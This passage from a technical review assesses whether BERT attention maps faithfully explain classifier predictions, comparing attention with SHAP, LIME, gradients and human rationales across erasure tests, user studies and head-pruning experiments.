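| DeBERTa | 22.8 | 14.1 | 49.3 | 33.2 |

Masking the tokens that attention ranked highest affected predictions about two thirds as much as masking the tokens that SHAP ranked highest. On tweets, both effects were smaller, and attention's was 56–65% of SHAP's. SHAP's lead is unsurprising because it computes its scores by masking words, as the test does. The lead is still meaningful, because the test measures what a developer wants to know when asking whether a word mattered.

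Firmawan and Darnoto didn't mask random tokens for comparison, so their results can't show that attention did better than chance. Their formula uses the absolute change in confidence, so a token also counts as important if masking it makes the model more confident. The effects are also surprisingly large, given that the reviews average 231 tokens and most of them probably express the same opinion several times.

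A bigger problem is that the tweet results don't fit the dataset's class balance. Only 5.8% of the tweets are hate speech, so a program that never predicted hate speech would be right 94.2% of the time. All four models scored lower, with accuracies from 85.1% to 91.3%. DeBERTa's F1 score, averaged over the two classes, is given as 0.898, but with its accuracy and that class balance it could not exceed about 0.76. Either the test set had a different balance or some of the figures are wrong.

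Wu and Ong's deletion test on BERT included a random order, and attention did no better than that. But their attention map combined all the layers, so the result doesn't contradict Firmawan and Darnoto's.

Some recent work no longer treats attention as a candidate explanation method. In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) present software that compares eight explanation methods on transformer classifiers, and attention is not among them. In their trial on film reviews with an XLM-R classifier, DeepLIFT had the best faithfulness scores overall. Mersha and Kalita, who worked on one of the 2025 papers that rated attention maps highly, wrote in February 2026, citing earlier studies, that raw attention weights do not reliably reflect a model's reasoning.

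### Highlighted words that push the other way

Attention weights are never negative, so an attention map colours a word the same way whether it supports the label or counts against it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a restaurant review containing "good service" and "horrible garbage". The classifier labels the review negative, and the attention map highlights both phrases as if they supported that label.

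One test removes the item with the largest absolute score and checks whether the model's confidence moves in the direction the score implies. For attention, a violation occurs when removing the item with the most attention raises the model's confidence in the predicted label.

Liu and colleagues used recurrent and convolutional networks for the text tasks. Their transformers were VisualBERT and LXMERT, relatives of BERT that answer questions about images, so the items were words or image regions. The table gives averages for these two models on two datasets. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores are also averaged over the results for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of items.

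| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.028 | 0.189 | 46.8% |
| Last-layer attention | 0.136 | 0.150 | 45.4% |
| Attention × vector length | 0.146 | 0.146 | 42.3% |
| Rollout | 0.073 | 0.190 | 43.4% |
| Relevance propagation, last layer | 0.148 | 0.153 | 46.1% |
| Input × gradient | 0.090 | 0.159 | 50.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.120 | 0.139 | 41.9% |
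| Attention × gradient, last layer | 0.127 | 0.145 | 28.7% |
| Relevance × attention gradient, all layers | 0.194 | 0.123 | 26.5% |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | 0.318 | 0.093 | 21.2% |

Removing the items that last-layer attention ranked highest lowered the model's confidence much more than removing random items did, and last-layer attention beat both integrated gradients and input times gradient on comprehensiveness. But its top item counted against the prediction almost as often as a random item did. Rollout did worse than last-layer attention on comprehensiveness and no better than random on sufficiency. Combining attention with gradients across all layers was clearly the best method on all three measures.

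In the recurrent and convolutional networks, attention had a violation rate of 30.9%, compared with 42.5% for random scores, 9.5% for integrated gradients and 6.9% for attention times gradient. Violations became more common for almost all methods when Liu and colleagues added layers to these networks, which suggests that they may be a greater problem in a BERT model with 12 or 24 layers.

The test counts a tiny rise in confidence the same as a large one, so a method that picked items with almost no effect would also have a violation rate of about 50%. Some of attention's violations may therefore come from items that hardly matter, and a rate near 50% doesn't mean that half of the highlighted items strongly oppose the label.

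Liu and colleagues attribute the violations largely to the missing sign. To check this, they multiplied attention by only the sign of the gradient, and then by only its size. On Yelp reviews, the sign reduced violations from 31% to 16%, and the size reduced them to 15%. On AG News, the sign reduced them from 28% to 18%, and the size reduced them to 7%. The missing sign is therefore only part of the explanation. Attention also highlights the wrong words, and multiplying by gradient size corrects some of those errors.

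### What a one-layer model shows

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* compares attention, gradients and LIME mathematically. The model in its theorems has one attention layer and no residual connections or feed-forward networks. Its output is the score for a positive label, averaged over the heads. With one head, this score is

$$f = \sum_t \alpha_t u_t \qquad u_t = W_\ell v_t$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the weight from [CLS] to token *t*, $v_t$ is the token's value vector and $W_\ell$ is the output layer. The number $u_t$ is the token's push towards a positive label, or towards a negative one if it is below zero. The gradient with respect to the token's input vector is

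$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\left[W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{u_t - f}{\sqrt d}\,W_k^\top q\right]$$

The first term describes how changing the token would change the content it passes on. The second describes how the change would alter the token's attention weight, which matters more when the token's content differs from the current output. Both terms contain $\alpha_t$, which helps explain why attention and gradients partly agree.

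LIME replaces words with an unknown-word marker. For long texts, its score for a word that occurs once is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t u_t - \alpha_{h,t}\,u_{h,t}\right)$$

where $\alpha_{h,t}$ and $u_{h,t}$ are the weight and push of the marker in the same position. Suppose "film" has a weight of 0.5 and a push of 0.1, "dull" has a weight of 0.3 and a push of −2, and the marker has no push. LIME's scores are then about 0.08 for "film" and −0.9 for "dull". The attention map puts "film" first, although it contributes almost nothing.

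Attention can therefore rank words wrongly even in a single layer, where each value vector still belongs to one token. The theorems don't extend directly to BERT, since approximation errors may accumulate over several layers.

The paper also compares attention with LIME's scores for a six-layer model trained on IMDB, which reached 82% accuracy. For one negative review, the average first-layer attention correlated at 0.67 with the absolute values of LIME's scores and at −0.42 with the signed scores. A single review is little evidence, and most attention maps don't show first-layer attention.

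### Why not use a method built for the purpose?

Bastings and Filippova consider it impossible to argue that a developer who wants to know which words mattered to a prediction should use attention rather than a method designed to score words. They point out that even in machine translation, where people first used attention as an explanation, Ding and colleagues found that such methods matched words with their translations better than attention did.

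One argument for using attention weights is that they take less computation, since they come from the same run that produces the prediction. A plain gradient adds only one backward pass, but integrated gradients need many (Mersha and Kalita use 50 steps), and leave-one-out takes 180 runs for a review of 179 words. The difference matters to someone explaining millions of texts, but rarely to a developer studying a few hundred errors.

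Limited access to the model is a weaker reason for choosing attention weights over other methods, because someone who can read attention weights can usually compute gradients too. Software that only runs a model forwards may be an exception, but LIME, SHAP and leave-one-out need only the model's outputs. They work even on a model behind an online service that reveals neither weights nor gradients.

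The most serious reply is that a method designed to score words may still score them badly. Input times gradient needs only one backward pass, but it had lower comprehensiveness than raw attention in Liu and colleagues' transformers. Neely and colleagues found that methods designed to score words hardly agreed with each other on DistilBERT. Bastings and Filippova don't endorse any particular method, and they acknowledge that some have proved unreliable.

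This reply supports testing every method on the model in question, but it gives no reason to treat attention differently from other methods. The best method in Liu and colleagues' table combines attention weights with gradients from every layer. It needs only one backward pass, so saving compute is not a good reason to prefer the raw weights.

Bastings and Filippova's argument doesn't apply to every use of attention. They think research into what attention heads do is worthwhile. They also cite a study by Strout and colleagues in which people finished a task faster with attention trained on human explanations than with ordinary or random attention.

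### Texts with missing words

The main objection to erasure tests is that deleting a word can leave text, such as "a truly film", that is unlike the texts the classifier learned from. Bastings and Filippova, citing Hooker and colleagues, warn that a probability may fall because the text looks unfamiliar, rather than because an important word is missing. The formula for LIME shows a related problem, because a word's score also depends on how strongly the marker that replaces it pushes the prediction. If the marker had the same weight as "dull" and pushed equally strongly towards "negative", "dull" would score zero.

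Someone could also inflate the score by making a system respond differently to damaged texts than to complete ones. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that does this by detecting which kind of text the classifier has received. On a dataset about clinical trial results, it raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.13 to 0.61 and that of random highlights from 0.05 to 0.65, while the F1 score on complete texts stayed at 58.2. A high score from a developer with an interest in the result is therefore weak evidence that the highlighted words matter, even if the classifier performs normally.

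Researchers have tried several ways of making the damage less disruptive:

- Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights, because otherwise the combined vector would shrink in a way that never happened in training.
- Liu and colleagues averaged the results of three kinds of removal, which were deleting the item, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a mask token or, for an image region, a vector of zeros.
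- Dhaini and colleagues reject complete removal as inaccurate. Their measures randomly remove parts of the words' vectors, and the words' scores determine how much each one loses.

None of these fully solves the problem. The mask token appears in BERT's pre-training, but normally not in the texts used for fine-tuning. A vector with missing entries is also unlike those the model was trained on. A developer could fine-tune the classifier on texts with randomly masked words, but would then be testing a different model. Replacing "dull" with an ordinary word such as "long" keeps the sentence natural, but "long" may itself be evidence about the film, so averaging over several replacements would be better.

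Random removals give a rough idea of how much the objection matters. In Liu and colleagues' transformers, removing random items lowered confidence by only 0.028, compared with 0.136 for the items with the most attention. Removal alone therefore had little effect, and most of the drop for high-attention items must come from which items were selected. The sufficiency test is more vulnerable to the objection because it removes most of the input, and attention's result of 0.150 on that test was not far from the 0.189 for random scores. Firmawan and Darnoto report no random baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 11.3% change for BERT came from the mask token itself.

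Comparing methods is safer than interpreting the size of any one effect, provided that every method removes the same number of words. Even then, deleting a verb may damage a sentence more than deleting an adverb, so a method that favours verbs could have an unfair advantage. A stricter control would remove random words that are the same part of speech as the highlighted ones.

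## Comparing the map with human reasons and with the predicted class

An erasure test checks whether the classifier needed the highlighted words. Researchers can also test plausibility by comparing those words with the ones a person would give as reasons, or check whether the explanations of "negative" and "positive" labels differ. In the two 2025 papers, attention maps (AMV) did badly on both comparisons but had the best scores for robustness and consistency. The table shows each method's lowest and highest scores across the five models. Higher is better.

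| Method | Human agreement: reviews | Tweets | Contrastivity: reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.70–0.97 | 0.47–0.91 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.58–0.71 |
| SHAP | 0.41–0.66 | 0.52–0.73 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.20–0.64 | 0.37–0.72 | 0.58–0.94 | 0.71–0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.14–0.65 | 0.26–0.59 | 0.36–0.57 | 0.34–0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.06–0.37 | 0.10–0.41 | 0.39–0.75 | 0.41–0.80 |
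| InputXGradient | 0.07–0.31 | 0.10–0.40 | 0.39–0.75 | 0.37–0.80 |
| AMV | 0.07–0.17 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.04–0.15 | 0.07–0.18 |

### The right words in the wrong order

For the human-agreement score, Mersha and colleagues picked 100 texts at random from each dataset, and three machine-learning experts ranked the most important words in each. The score compares the experts' ranking with the explanation's ranking, position by position. Let rel(*k*) be 1 if both lists have the same word at rank *k*, and 0 otherwise. P(*k*) is the share of matches among the first *k* ranks. For a text with *n* ranked words, the score is

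$$AP = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} P(k)\,\text{rel}(k)$$

The published figure is the mean over all texts. Average precision normally gives credit for a correct word at any rank, but this version requires the same word at the same rank. In the paper's example, the experts rank the words of a favourable review as fantastic, fascinating, absolutely, delightful, movie. An explanation with the same five words can score anything from 0 to 1, depending on their order.

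| Explanation's ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Same as the experts' | 1.00 |
| Last two words swapped | 0.60 |
| First two words swapped | 0.29 |
| First word moved to the end | 0.00 |

An explanation that contained exactly the right five words in random order would average about 0.12, compared with 0.27 for three words and 0.04 for ten. AMV's scores of 0.06 to 0.21 could therefore come from a map that highlights the right words but orders them badly, or from one that mostly highlights the wrong words. Mersha and colleagues defend the strict matching as necessary in fields such as healthcare, where a misread explanation can do serious harm, but a map that ranks "movie" just above "delightful" seems unlikely to harm anyone.

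LIME's top score is suspiciously high for such a strict measure. With five ranked words, the best imperfect score is 0.8, for a list that is wrong only in last place. A mean of 0.9685 would therefore require a perfect match on at least 85 of the 100 reviews, even though LIME samples at random. The code may have scored the lists more leniently than the formula does. Mersha and colleagues don't report how closely the three experts agreed or how their rankings were combined.

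People often disagree about reasons, which limits how well any explanation can match them. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how closely annotators agreed on which words made a post hateful or offensive. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.49 for the English dataset HateXplain and 0.62 for a Portuguese dataset.

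On TinyBERT and BERT-base, integrated gradients and InputXGradient had lower human agreement than AMV on both datasets. Low agreement is not always a fault. If a classifier labels reviews by the word "film", a faithful map has to highlight "film", even though the experts would mark it wrong.

### One map for every label

Contrastivity is meant to measure how far an explanation separates the classes. If *P* holds the words' shares of importance for one class and *Q* their shares for another, the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

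$$KL(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

Suppose "dull" and "film" have shares of 0.8 and 0.2 in the explanation for "negative", and 0.2 and 0.8 in the explanation for "positive". With natural logarithms, the divergence between the two explanations is 0.83. It would be zero if they were the same.

The score should always be zero for a raw attention map. BERT computes attention before it scores any label, so each text has only one map. AMV's scores of 0.04 to 0.18 must come from something else, and neither paper explains how AMV produced a second map. The researchers may have compared maps of different texts, one from each class, in which case the score partly measures how the texts differ. They may also have used a version of AMV that depends on the label, as one of the methods they cite does.

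The scores of the other methods are also hard to interpret. With two labels, the probabilities sum to 1, so a word that raises one lowers the other by the same amount, and LIME's word scores for "positive" are its scores for "negative" with the signs reversed. Ignoring the signs would make the two explanations identical, with a divergence of zero. Keeping only the words that support each label would leave no overlap, and the divergence would be infinite. LIME's reported scores of 0.58 to 0.72 on reviews must come from some other conversion, which the papers don't describe.

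A high contrastivity score isn't necessarily good, because two unrelated random maps would also differ a lot. Relevance propagation had the highest contrastivity on DeBERTa-xlarge (0.9371) but also the worst robustness score (0.9124). Noisy word scores could explain both results, though differences in scale could also explain the robustness score.

Still, an attention map is the same for every label, so it can't explain why the classifier chose "negative" over "positive". Gradient times attention can address that question because it depends on the label.

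### What the combined score adds up

Mersha and colleagues combine the four measures with equal weights, after subtracting the robustness score from 1 so that higher is better throughout:

$$\text{total} = 0.25\,(\text{agreement} + \text{consistency} + \text{contrastivity} + 1 - \text{robustness})$$

For BERT-base on reviews, AMV's total comes to 0.25 × (0.1459 + 0.9999 + 0.1168 + 0.9977), or 0.565, but the printed total is 0.5241. Only the two TinyBERT totals match the values calculated from their parts.

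| Model | Reviews: recomputed | Printed | Tweets: recomputed | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 0.5796 | 0.5796 | 0.5991 | 0.5991 |
| BERT-base | 0.5651 | 0.5241 | 0.5839 | 0.5920 |
| BERT-large | 0.5489 | 0.5637 | 0.5634 | 0.5733 |
| XLM-R large | 0.5390 | 0.5561 | 0.5493 | 0.5593 |
| DeBERTa-xlarge | 0.5241 | 0.5442 | 0.5305 | 0.5436 |

The figure printed for BERT-base on reviews is the correct figure for DeBERTa-xlarge, so someone may have copied it into the wrong column. Other rows have errors too. SHAP's printed totals for the first four models are the same on tweets as on reviews, although the underlying scores differ.

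Some of these errors affect the comparison between methods. On BERT-base, the printed totals put integrated gradients far ahead of AMV, at 0.7199 to 0.5241 on reviews and 0.7078 to 0.5920 on tweets. The recomputed totals are almost level, at 0.573 to 0.565 on reviews and 0.578 to 0.584 on tweets. In the January paper, most of Grad-CAM's totals are between 0.66 and 0.73, even though its consistency scores are strongly negative. For TinyBERT on reviews, the printed total of 0.6621 is correct only if the consistency score's minus sign is dropped. With the sign, the total is 0.18, far below AMV's.

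Consistency and robustness contribute about 0.50 to each of AMV's totals. Half of that comes from comparing attention with attention, and the other half from changes that may be small only because the weights are small. A total of 0.55 therefore doesn't mean AMV is moderately good overall.

### Experts' reasons for calling news biased

Chen and colleagues compared attention with human reasons using a less strict measure. Their dataset has 2,762 sentences from American news outlets, half of them biased. Trained annotators marked the words that made a sentence biased, on average 1.7 tokens in a sentence of 31.

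The measure, called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen marked token scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If "dull" is the only marked word in "a truly dull film" and the map ranks it second, it scores higher than two of the other three words, and the AUROC is 0.67. The order among the marked words does not affect the AUROC.

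| Model | Training | Last-layer [CLS] attention | Rollout | Gradient × attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Standard | 0.523 | 0.497 | 0.583 |
| | With rationales | 0.476 | 0.506 | 0.566 |
| BERT-large | Standard | 0.554 | 0.515 | 0.621 |
| | With rationales | 0.487 | 0.496 | 0.535 |
| RoBERTa-base | Standard | 0.492 | 0.426 | 0.687 |
| | With rationales | 0.575 | 0.465 | 0.674 |
| RoBERTa-large | Standard | 0.470 | 0.484 | 0.620 |
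| | With rationales | 0.512 | 0.522 | 0.661 |

In the standard models, [CLS] attention found the experts' words about as well as chance. The standard deviations were 0.22 to 0.28. If these describe the spread across the roughly 207 biased test sentences, the averages are uncertain by about 0.02, and only BERT-large's 0.554 is clearly above chance. Rollout was no better. Gradient times attention did best on all four models, which suggests that raw attention does poorly partly because it leaves out the label and ignores the value vectors. Because the measure ignores the order of the marked words, these results are stronger evidence than AMV's human-agreement scores that raw attention is implausible.

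### Training attention to match people

The rows labelled "with rationales" come from models that Chen and colleagues trained to attend to the words experts had marked. They added a second term to the training loss, the mean squared difference between the scaled last-layer [CLS] attention and a target of 1 for each marked token and 0 for the rest. [CLS] attention moved closer to the experts' choices in both RoBERTa models but further away in both BERT models, even though the added term trained this attention directly.

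The training target may be part of the reason. Because experts marked so few tokens, a map that put all its weight on the separator would have an error of only about 0.09, if the calculation includes separators. The extra term also had a fairly low weight of 0.5. Chen and colleagues chose this value because it raised the AUROC of gradient times attention in BERT-base from 0.623 to 0.658 on validation data, but the AUROC fell on the test data.

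A stronger version of this training did produce human-like maps. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained one head in layer 8 of BERT-base to attend to the words that HateXplain annotators had marked, giving the extra term a weight of 10. The table compares the result with published figures for ordinary BERT attention.

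| Measure | Ordinary BERT | Trained on rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| Overlap with human highlights (IoU F1) | 0.130 | 0.539 |
| Ranking of the marked words (AUPRC) | 0.778 | 0.753 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | −0.013 |

The overlap score counts a highlight as a match only if the shared words make up more than half of all the words in the two selections combined. This score quadrupled, but the ranking score, which doesn't depend on how many words count as highlighted, fell slightly. Much of the gain may therefore come from how sharply the map separates highlighted words from the rest rather than from a better ranking.

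The evidence for Eilertsen and colleagues' claim that the new explanations are more faithful is mixed, since sufficiency improved but comprehensiveness fell a little. They also found that training worked about equally well on any head in layers 6 to 11 and hardly affected classification. If developers can make any one of these heads match human highlights without changing the classifier's performance, the chosen head's map reveals little about how the whole network reaches its decision.

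Muscato and colleagues compared this method with masked rationale prediction, in which BERT first learns to predict which words people marked and then learns the labels. On the English data, the attention-trained model had much higher overlap with people (0.539 against 0.141) but lower comprehensiveness (0.417 against 0.479). On the Portuguese data, it had both higher overlap (0.716 against 0.447) and higher comprehensiveness (0.454 against 0.158). A more plausible map can therefore be either more or less faithful, as measured by comprehensiveness.

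### ExpNet

Training attention changes the classifier. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) instead leaves BERT-base unchanged and trains ExpNet, a separate network with only 417 parameters, to turn BERT's attention into human-like highlights. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, one in each direction between the token and [CLS] for each of the 12 heads. It uses these weights to estimate the probability that a person would highlight the token.

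Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on a third. The tasks were sentiment, grammatical acceptability and hate speech. The table gives F1 scores for agreement with human highlights.

| Method | Sentiment | Grammar | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Best of 13 existing methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
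| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet came first on every task, but it had the advantage that it could vary the number of words it highlighted, while the other methods had to highlight a fixed number. For grammar that number was 15, which seems to be more words than most of the test sentences contain. Raw attention highlighted all of the marked words in that task, but only 21% of its highlights were correct, so it probably highlighted almost every word. On sentiment, ExpNet highlighted nearly three times as many words as raw attention, and a smaller share of them were correct (28.5% against 36.4%).

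AUROC avoids this problem because it needs no cut-off. ExpNet scored above 0.7 on all three tasks, well ahead of the methods that use attention alone. Some gradient-based methods did slightly better on grammar and hate speech. BERT's attention therefore contains information about which words people consider important, and a simple average over heads loses much of it.

The human reference is less reliable than it appears. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the training highlights for sentiment and grammar. Mihaila states that two people annotated the test sets independently, but writes in the appendix that they verified a subset of highlights that the model had generated. People who check existing highlights tend to agree with each other more than people who mark the text themselves. The score for random highlights on grammar is also inconsistent, at 0.387 in one table and 0.259 in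 another. The higher figure would beat all 13 existing methods.

Mihaila didn't test whether ExpNet's highlights are faithful, and none of this shows that they are. The paper argues that agreement with people is a sounder standard than erasure tests because erasure tests have known weaknesses. The weaknesses are real, but agreement with people doesn't measure whether the classifier relied on the highlighted words. If a classifier labels "a truly dull film" negative because of "film", ExpNet's training still rewards highlighting "dull", which would hide the fault that a developer needs to find. Mihaila also trained ExpNet only on texts that BERT had classified correctly.

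One of Mihaila's experiments shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. On hate speech, a version of ExpNet that used only the weights from each token to [CLS] scored 0.503, better than the full version. In the last layer, those weights have no effect on the label, so the most human-like highlights on this task came from weights that could not have influenced the prediction.

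### Whether attention maps help people

An explanation may be useful even if it doesn't match the words people would choose. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tested this in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* with 480 people, who each judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. The participants saw ten highlighted words per review but not the model's prediction. Depending on the group, the highlights came from BERT's last-layer [CLS] attention, from LIME applied to BERT, or from a simple linear model. Half of the participants had a tutorial first.

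People were most accurate with the linear model's highlights, less accurate with LIME's and least accurate with attention, although BERT was more accurate than the linear model (90.9% against 86.3%). All differences between the methods were statistically significant.

A likely cause is that attention weights have no sign, so they can't show which label a word supports. LIME and the linear model marked words in green if they suggested a genuine review and in red if they suggested a fake one, while attention highlights came only in shades of blue. In a separate experiment with another 480 people, Lai and colleagues used only the linear model. Highlights in one colour didn't improve accuracy significantly over no highlights, but red and green ones raised it from about 60% to about 70%.

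However, the red and green words also reveal much of the model's answer. Participants may have just counted the colours and followed the majority. Also showing them the predicted label did not significantly improve their accuracy further, which fits that interpretation. Better accuracy in this study is therefore weak evidence that people understood the model.

*Attention cannot be an Explanation*, by Akula and Zhu (2022), has little bearing on BERT despite its title. Akula and Zhu use "attention" for any heatmap over an image, including those made with LIME and Grad-CAM, and they tested an image classifier without transformer attention. The 180 participants looked at photographs of birds and the classifier's predictions. People who saw heatmaps were no better at predicting when the classifier would be right or wrong than people who saw no explanation. Explanations that named visual concepts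 or showed what would have changed the prediction did help. Each of the nine groups had only about 20 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from heatmaps.

A newer study, *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), did use attention weights on text. Five medical experts each sorted 200 article abstracts by type of study. Highlights in the text showed last-layer attention, averaged over heads, from XLNet, a relative of BERT. The highest average rating the experts gave the highlights was around 3 out of 5, while they rated the model's predicted probability above 4 on average.

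The ratings also depended on how the software displayed the weights. For systematic reviews, the experts gave shaded backgrounds an average helpfulness rating of 2.58 and bars under the words 1.75, although bars show the size of a weight more precisely. Ratings like these can help a designer choose a display, but they aren't evidence about the weights themselves.

Carvallo and colleagues asked the experts how helpful the highlights were, but didn't report whether the highlights helped them sort the abstracts more accurately. XLNet had an average F1 score of 0.97 on this task, so it made few errors that a map could have helped the experts catch. To test whether attention maps help people check a classifier, researchers would need to use texts that the classifier often gets wrong and count how many errors people catch with and without the map.

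## From an attention map to a claim about reasoning

In the March 2025 paper, Mersha and colleagues call what their consistency score measures "attention-based reasoning". They present the score as a way to learn "whether attention weights serve as a reliable indicator of reasoning similarity" between models. The score can't answer that question because it already uses attention to measure reasoning.

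The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) similarly describes attention methods as offering "a more direct view into model reasoning" than word scores do, but warns that attention may not reflect the true reasoning process, since different weights can give similar outputs.

### What the phrase would require

An attention map would show a BERT classifier's reasoning only if a weight on a position were a weight on the word shown there, the prediction depended on the weights, and the steps that turn words into a label happened mainly in attention.

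BERT doesn't meet the requirement about positions, because its layers mix the content of different words. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) built a small language model that does. In one version, every attention head takes its value vectors from the original word vectors, which stay frozen through all six layers, while information computed from context goes into a separate set of vectors. A last-layer weight on "dull" therefore applies only to that word. The prediction error was about 3% higher than in a comparable model without the separation, which is a modest increase, at least at this size (under 30 million parameters).

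Even in that model, attention only retrieves content, and feed-forward networks do much of the transforming. The same division exists in BERT. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) estimates that attention accounts for roughly a third of BERT's parameters. The query and key matrices, which set the weights, hold only about 14 million of BERT-base's 110 million. Parameter counts are a crude guide to where reasoning happens, since a small component can have a decisive effect. But an attention map doesn't show what the rest of the network does with the content it receives.

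The same attention output can lead to opposite scores, depending on the feed-forward network that processes it. Suppose a head passes on an amount *n* of "not" and an amount *d* of "dull", and each of two feed-forward networks turns these amounts into a score for "negative". Network A uses *d* alone. Network B uses *d* − 2 × max(0, *n* + *d* − 0.5), which reverses the score when both words are present.

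| Text | Weight on "not" | Weight on "dull" | Score in A | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dull film | (absent) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| not a dull film | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The two networks produce opposite outputs for "not a dull film" from identical attention weights. The map correctly shows that both words received attention, but only the feed-forward network determines how those words affect the output.

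### The case for attention

The best evidence for a link between attention and reasoning comes from individual heads. Clark and colleagues tested each head in pre-trained BERT on grammar by linking each word to the other word that got the most weight. For each grammatical relation, they compared the best head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. The table shows what percentage of the time each found the right word.

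| Relation | Best head | Fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Article or other determiner to its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Passive auxiliary to its verb | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessive to its noun | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Adjective to its noun | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Subject to its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4 | 70.2 |

The high scores are impressive because BERT was never trained on grammatical labels. Another head linked expressions such as pronouns to an earlier mention of the same thing with 65% accuracy, compared with 52% for a rule that looks for a matching main word and 69% for a more elaborate set of rules. Clark and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the attention weights of all the heads, combined with ordinary word vectors. For 77% of words, it correctly identified the word they depend on, so the heads jointly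 carry much more grammatical information than any one of them.

Some heads track only part of the relation they are labelled with. In *Universal Dependencies according to BERT* (2020), one head links adjectives to nouns up to two positions away, while another links more distant pairs, such as "stable" and "economy" in "a stable, green economy". *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and Bordia, 2019) also found heads that track single relations in BERT and RoBERTa, but no head that parsed whole sentences much better than a trivial baseline. Fine-tuning on two tasks, one of them about grammar, barely changed this result.

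Attention patterns are also part of mechanisms that researchers have traced from input to output. Chen and colleagues mention a well-known case in GPT-2, a text-generating model, where several heads together identify which of two people in a sentence is the indirect object. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lu and colleagues on BERT-type models that rank search results. They found a mechanism that resembles a standard keyword-matching formula but also matches related meanings.

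This evidence justifies studying attention, but it gives little support to the usual attention map as an explanation. The evidence concerns particular heads, and often the weights between two ordinary words, whereas the usual map averages the heads and shows the weights from [CLS]. In the work on mechanisms, the attention pattern was also only a starting point, and researchers had to intervene in the model to show that it mattered.

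### Heads that track a relation and heads the prediction needs

A head may track a grammatical relation that the classifier never uses. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues found an example in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019). They took 473 short sentences that linguists had marked for semantic roles, such as who feels an emotion. Two of BERT-base's 144 heads gave these relations unusually large weights. In "He was becoming agitated", for instance, both put a high weight on "he" when processing "agitated".

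Kovaleva and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on seven language tasks and disabled heads one at a time. Disabling either of the two role-tracking heads didn't lower accuracy on any task. Semantic roles may still matter to these tasks, since another head may supply the same information. But a reader who saw only the attention pattern would have had reason to think these two heads contributed to the predictions, and the test didn't confirm that.

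On every task, disabling some heads improved the results, by up to 1.2 percentage points for a single head. Disabling the whole first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points on RTE, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. But RTE's validation set has only 277 examples, so 3.2 points is about nine examples. Anyone who tries 144 heads will also probably find one whose removal helps by chance.

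In one case, the attention pattern and the test agreed. Models fine-tuned on RTE and on a sentence-similarity task both relied on the same two heads, which gave high weights to words that appeared in both sentences. Comparing sentences word by word is a sensible strategy for these tasks, so the agreement is reasonable evidence of what the heads contribute. Kovaleva and colleagues found no similar interpretation for the heads that mattered on the other tasks.

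Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a head by giving every token an equal weight, which suits a question about attention weights because the head still passes on content but loses its attention pattern. Michel and colleagues set the head's whole output to zero, which also removes the content. A drop in accuracy after zeroing the output shows that the head matters, but not that its attention pattern does.

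Michel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base to judge how two sentences relate and found that removing a single head usually had little effect. They could also reduce any one layer to its best head without a statistically significant loss in accuracy. When they removed heads across the whole network, starting with the least important, accuracy held up until about 40% were gone and then fell sharply. Testing one head at a time therefore underestimates how much the model depends on its heads as a group. Kadem and Zheng explain that this happens because if two heads do the same job, removing either has little effect, while removing both may have a large one.

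*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) gives the best evidence from removing heads in favour of attention as an explanation. The study continued training a translation model while pushing it to switch heads off. With only 4 of 48 heads left in the part that reads the source text, translation quality on film subtitles fell by just 0.25 points from the full model's score of about 32. The heads with recognisable functions, such as tracking subjects and objects, were switched off last. A model with 17 heads still had all the functions, and when fewer remained, some heads took over the functions of others. The functions evidently mattered for translation, but they could move between heads. The extra training could also have reorganised the model, so the result describes the pruned model better than the original.

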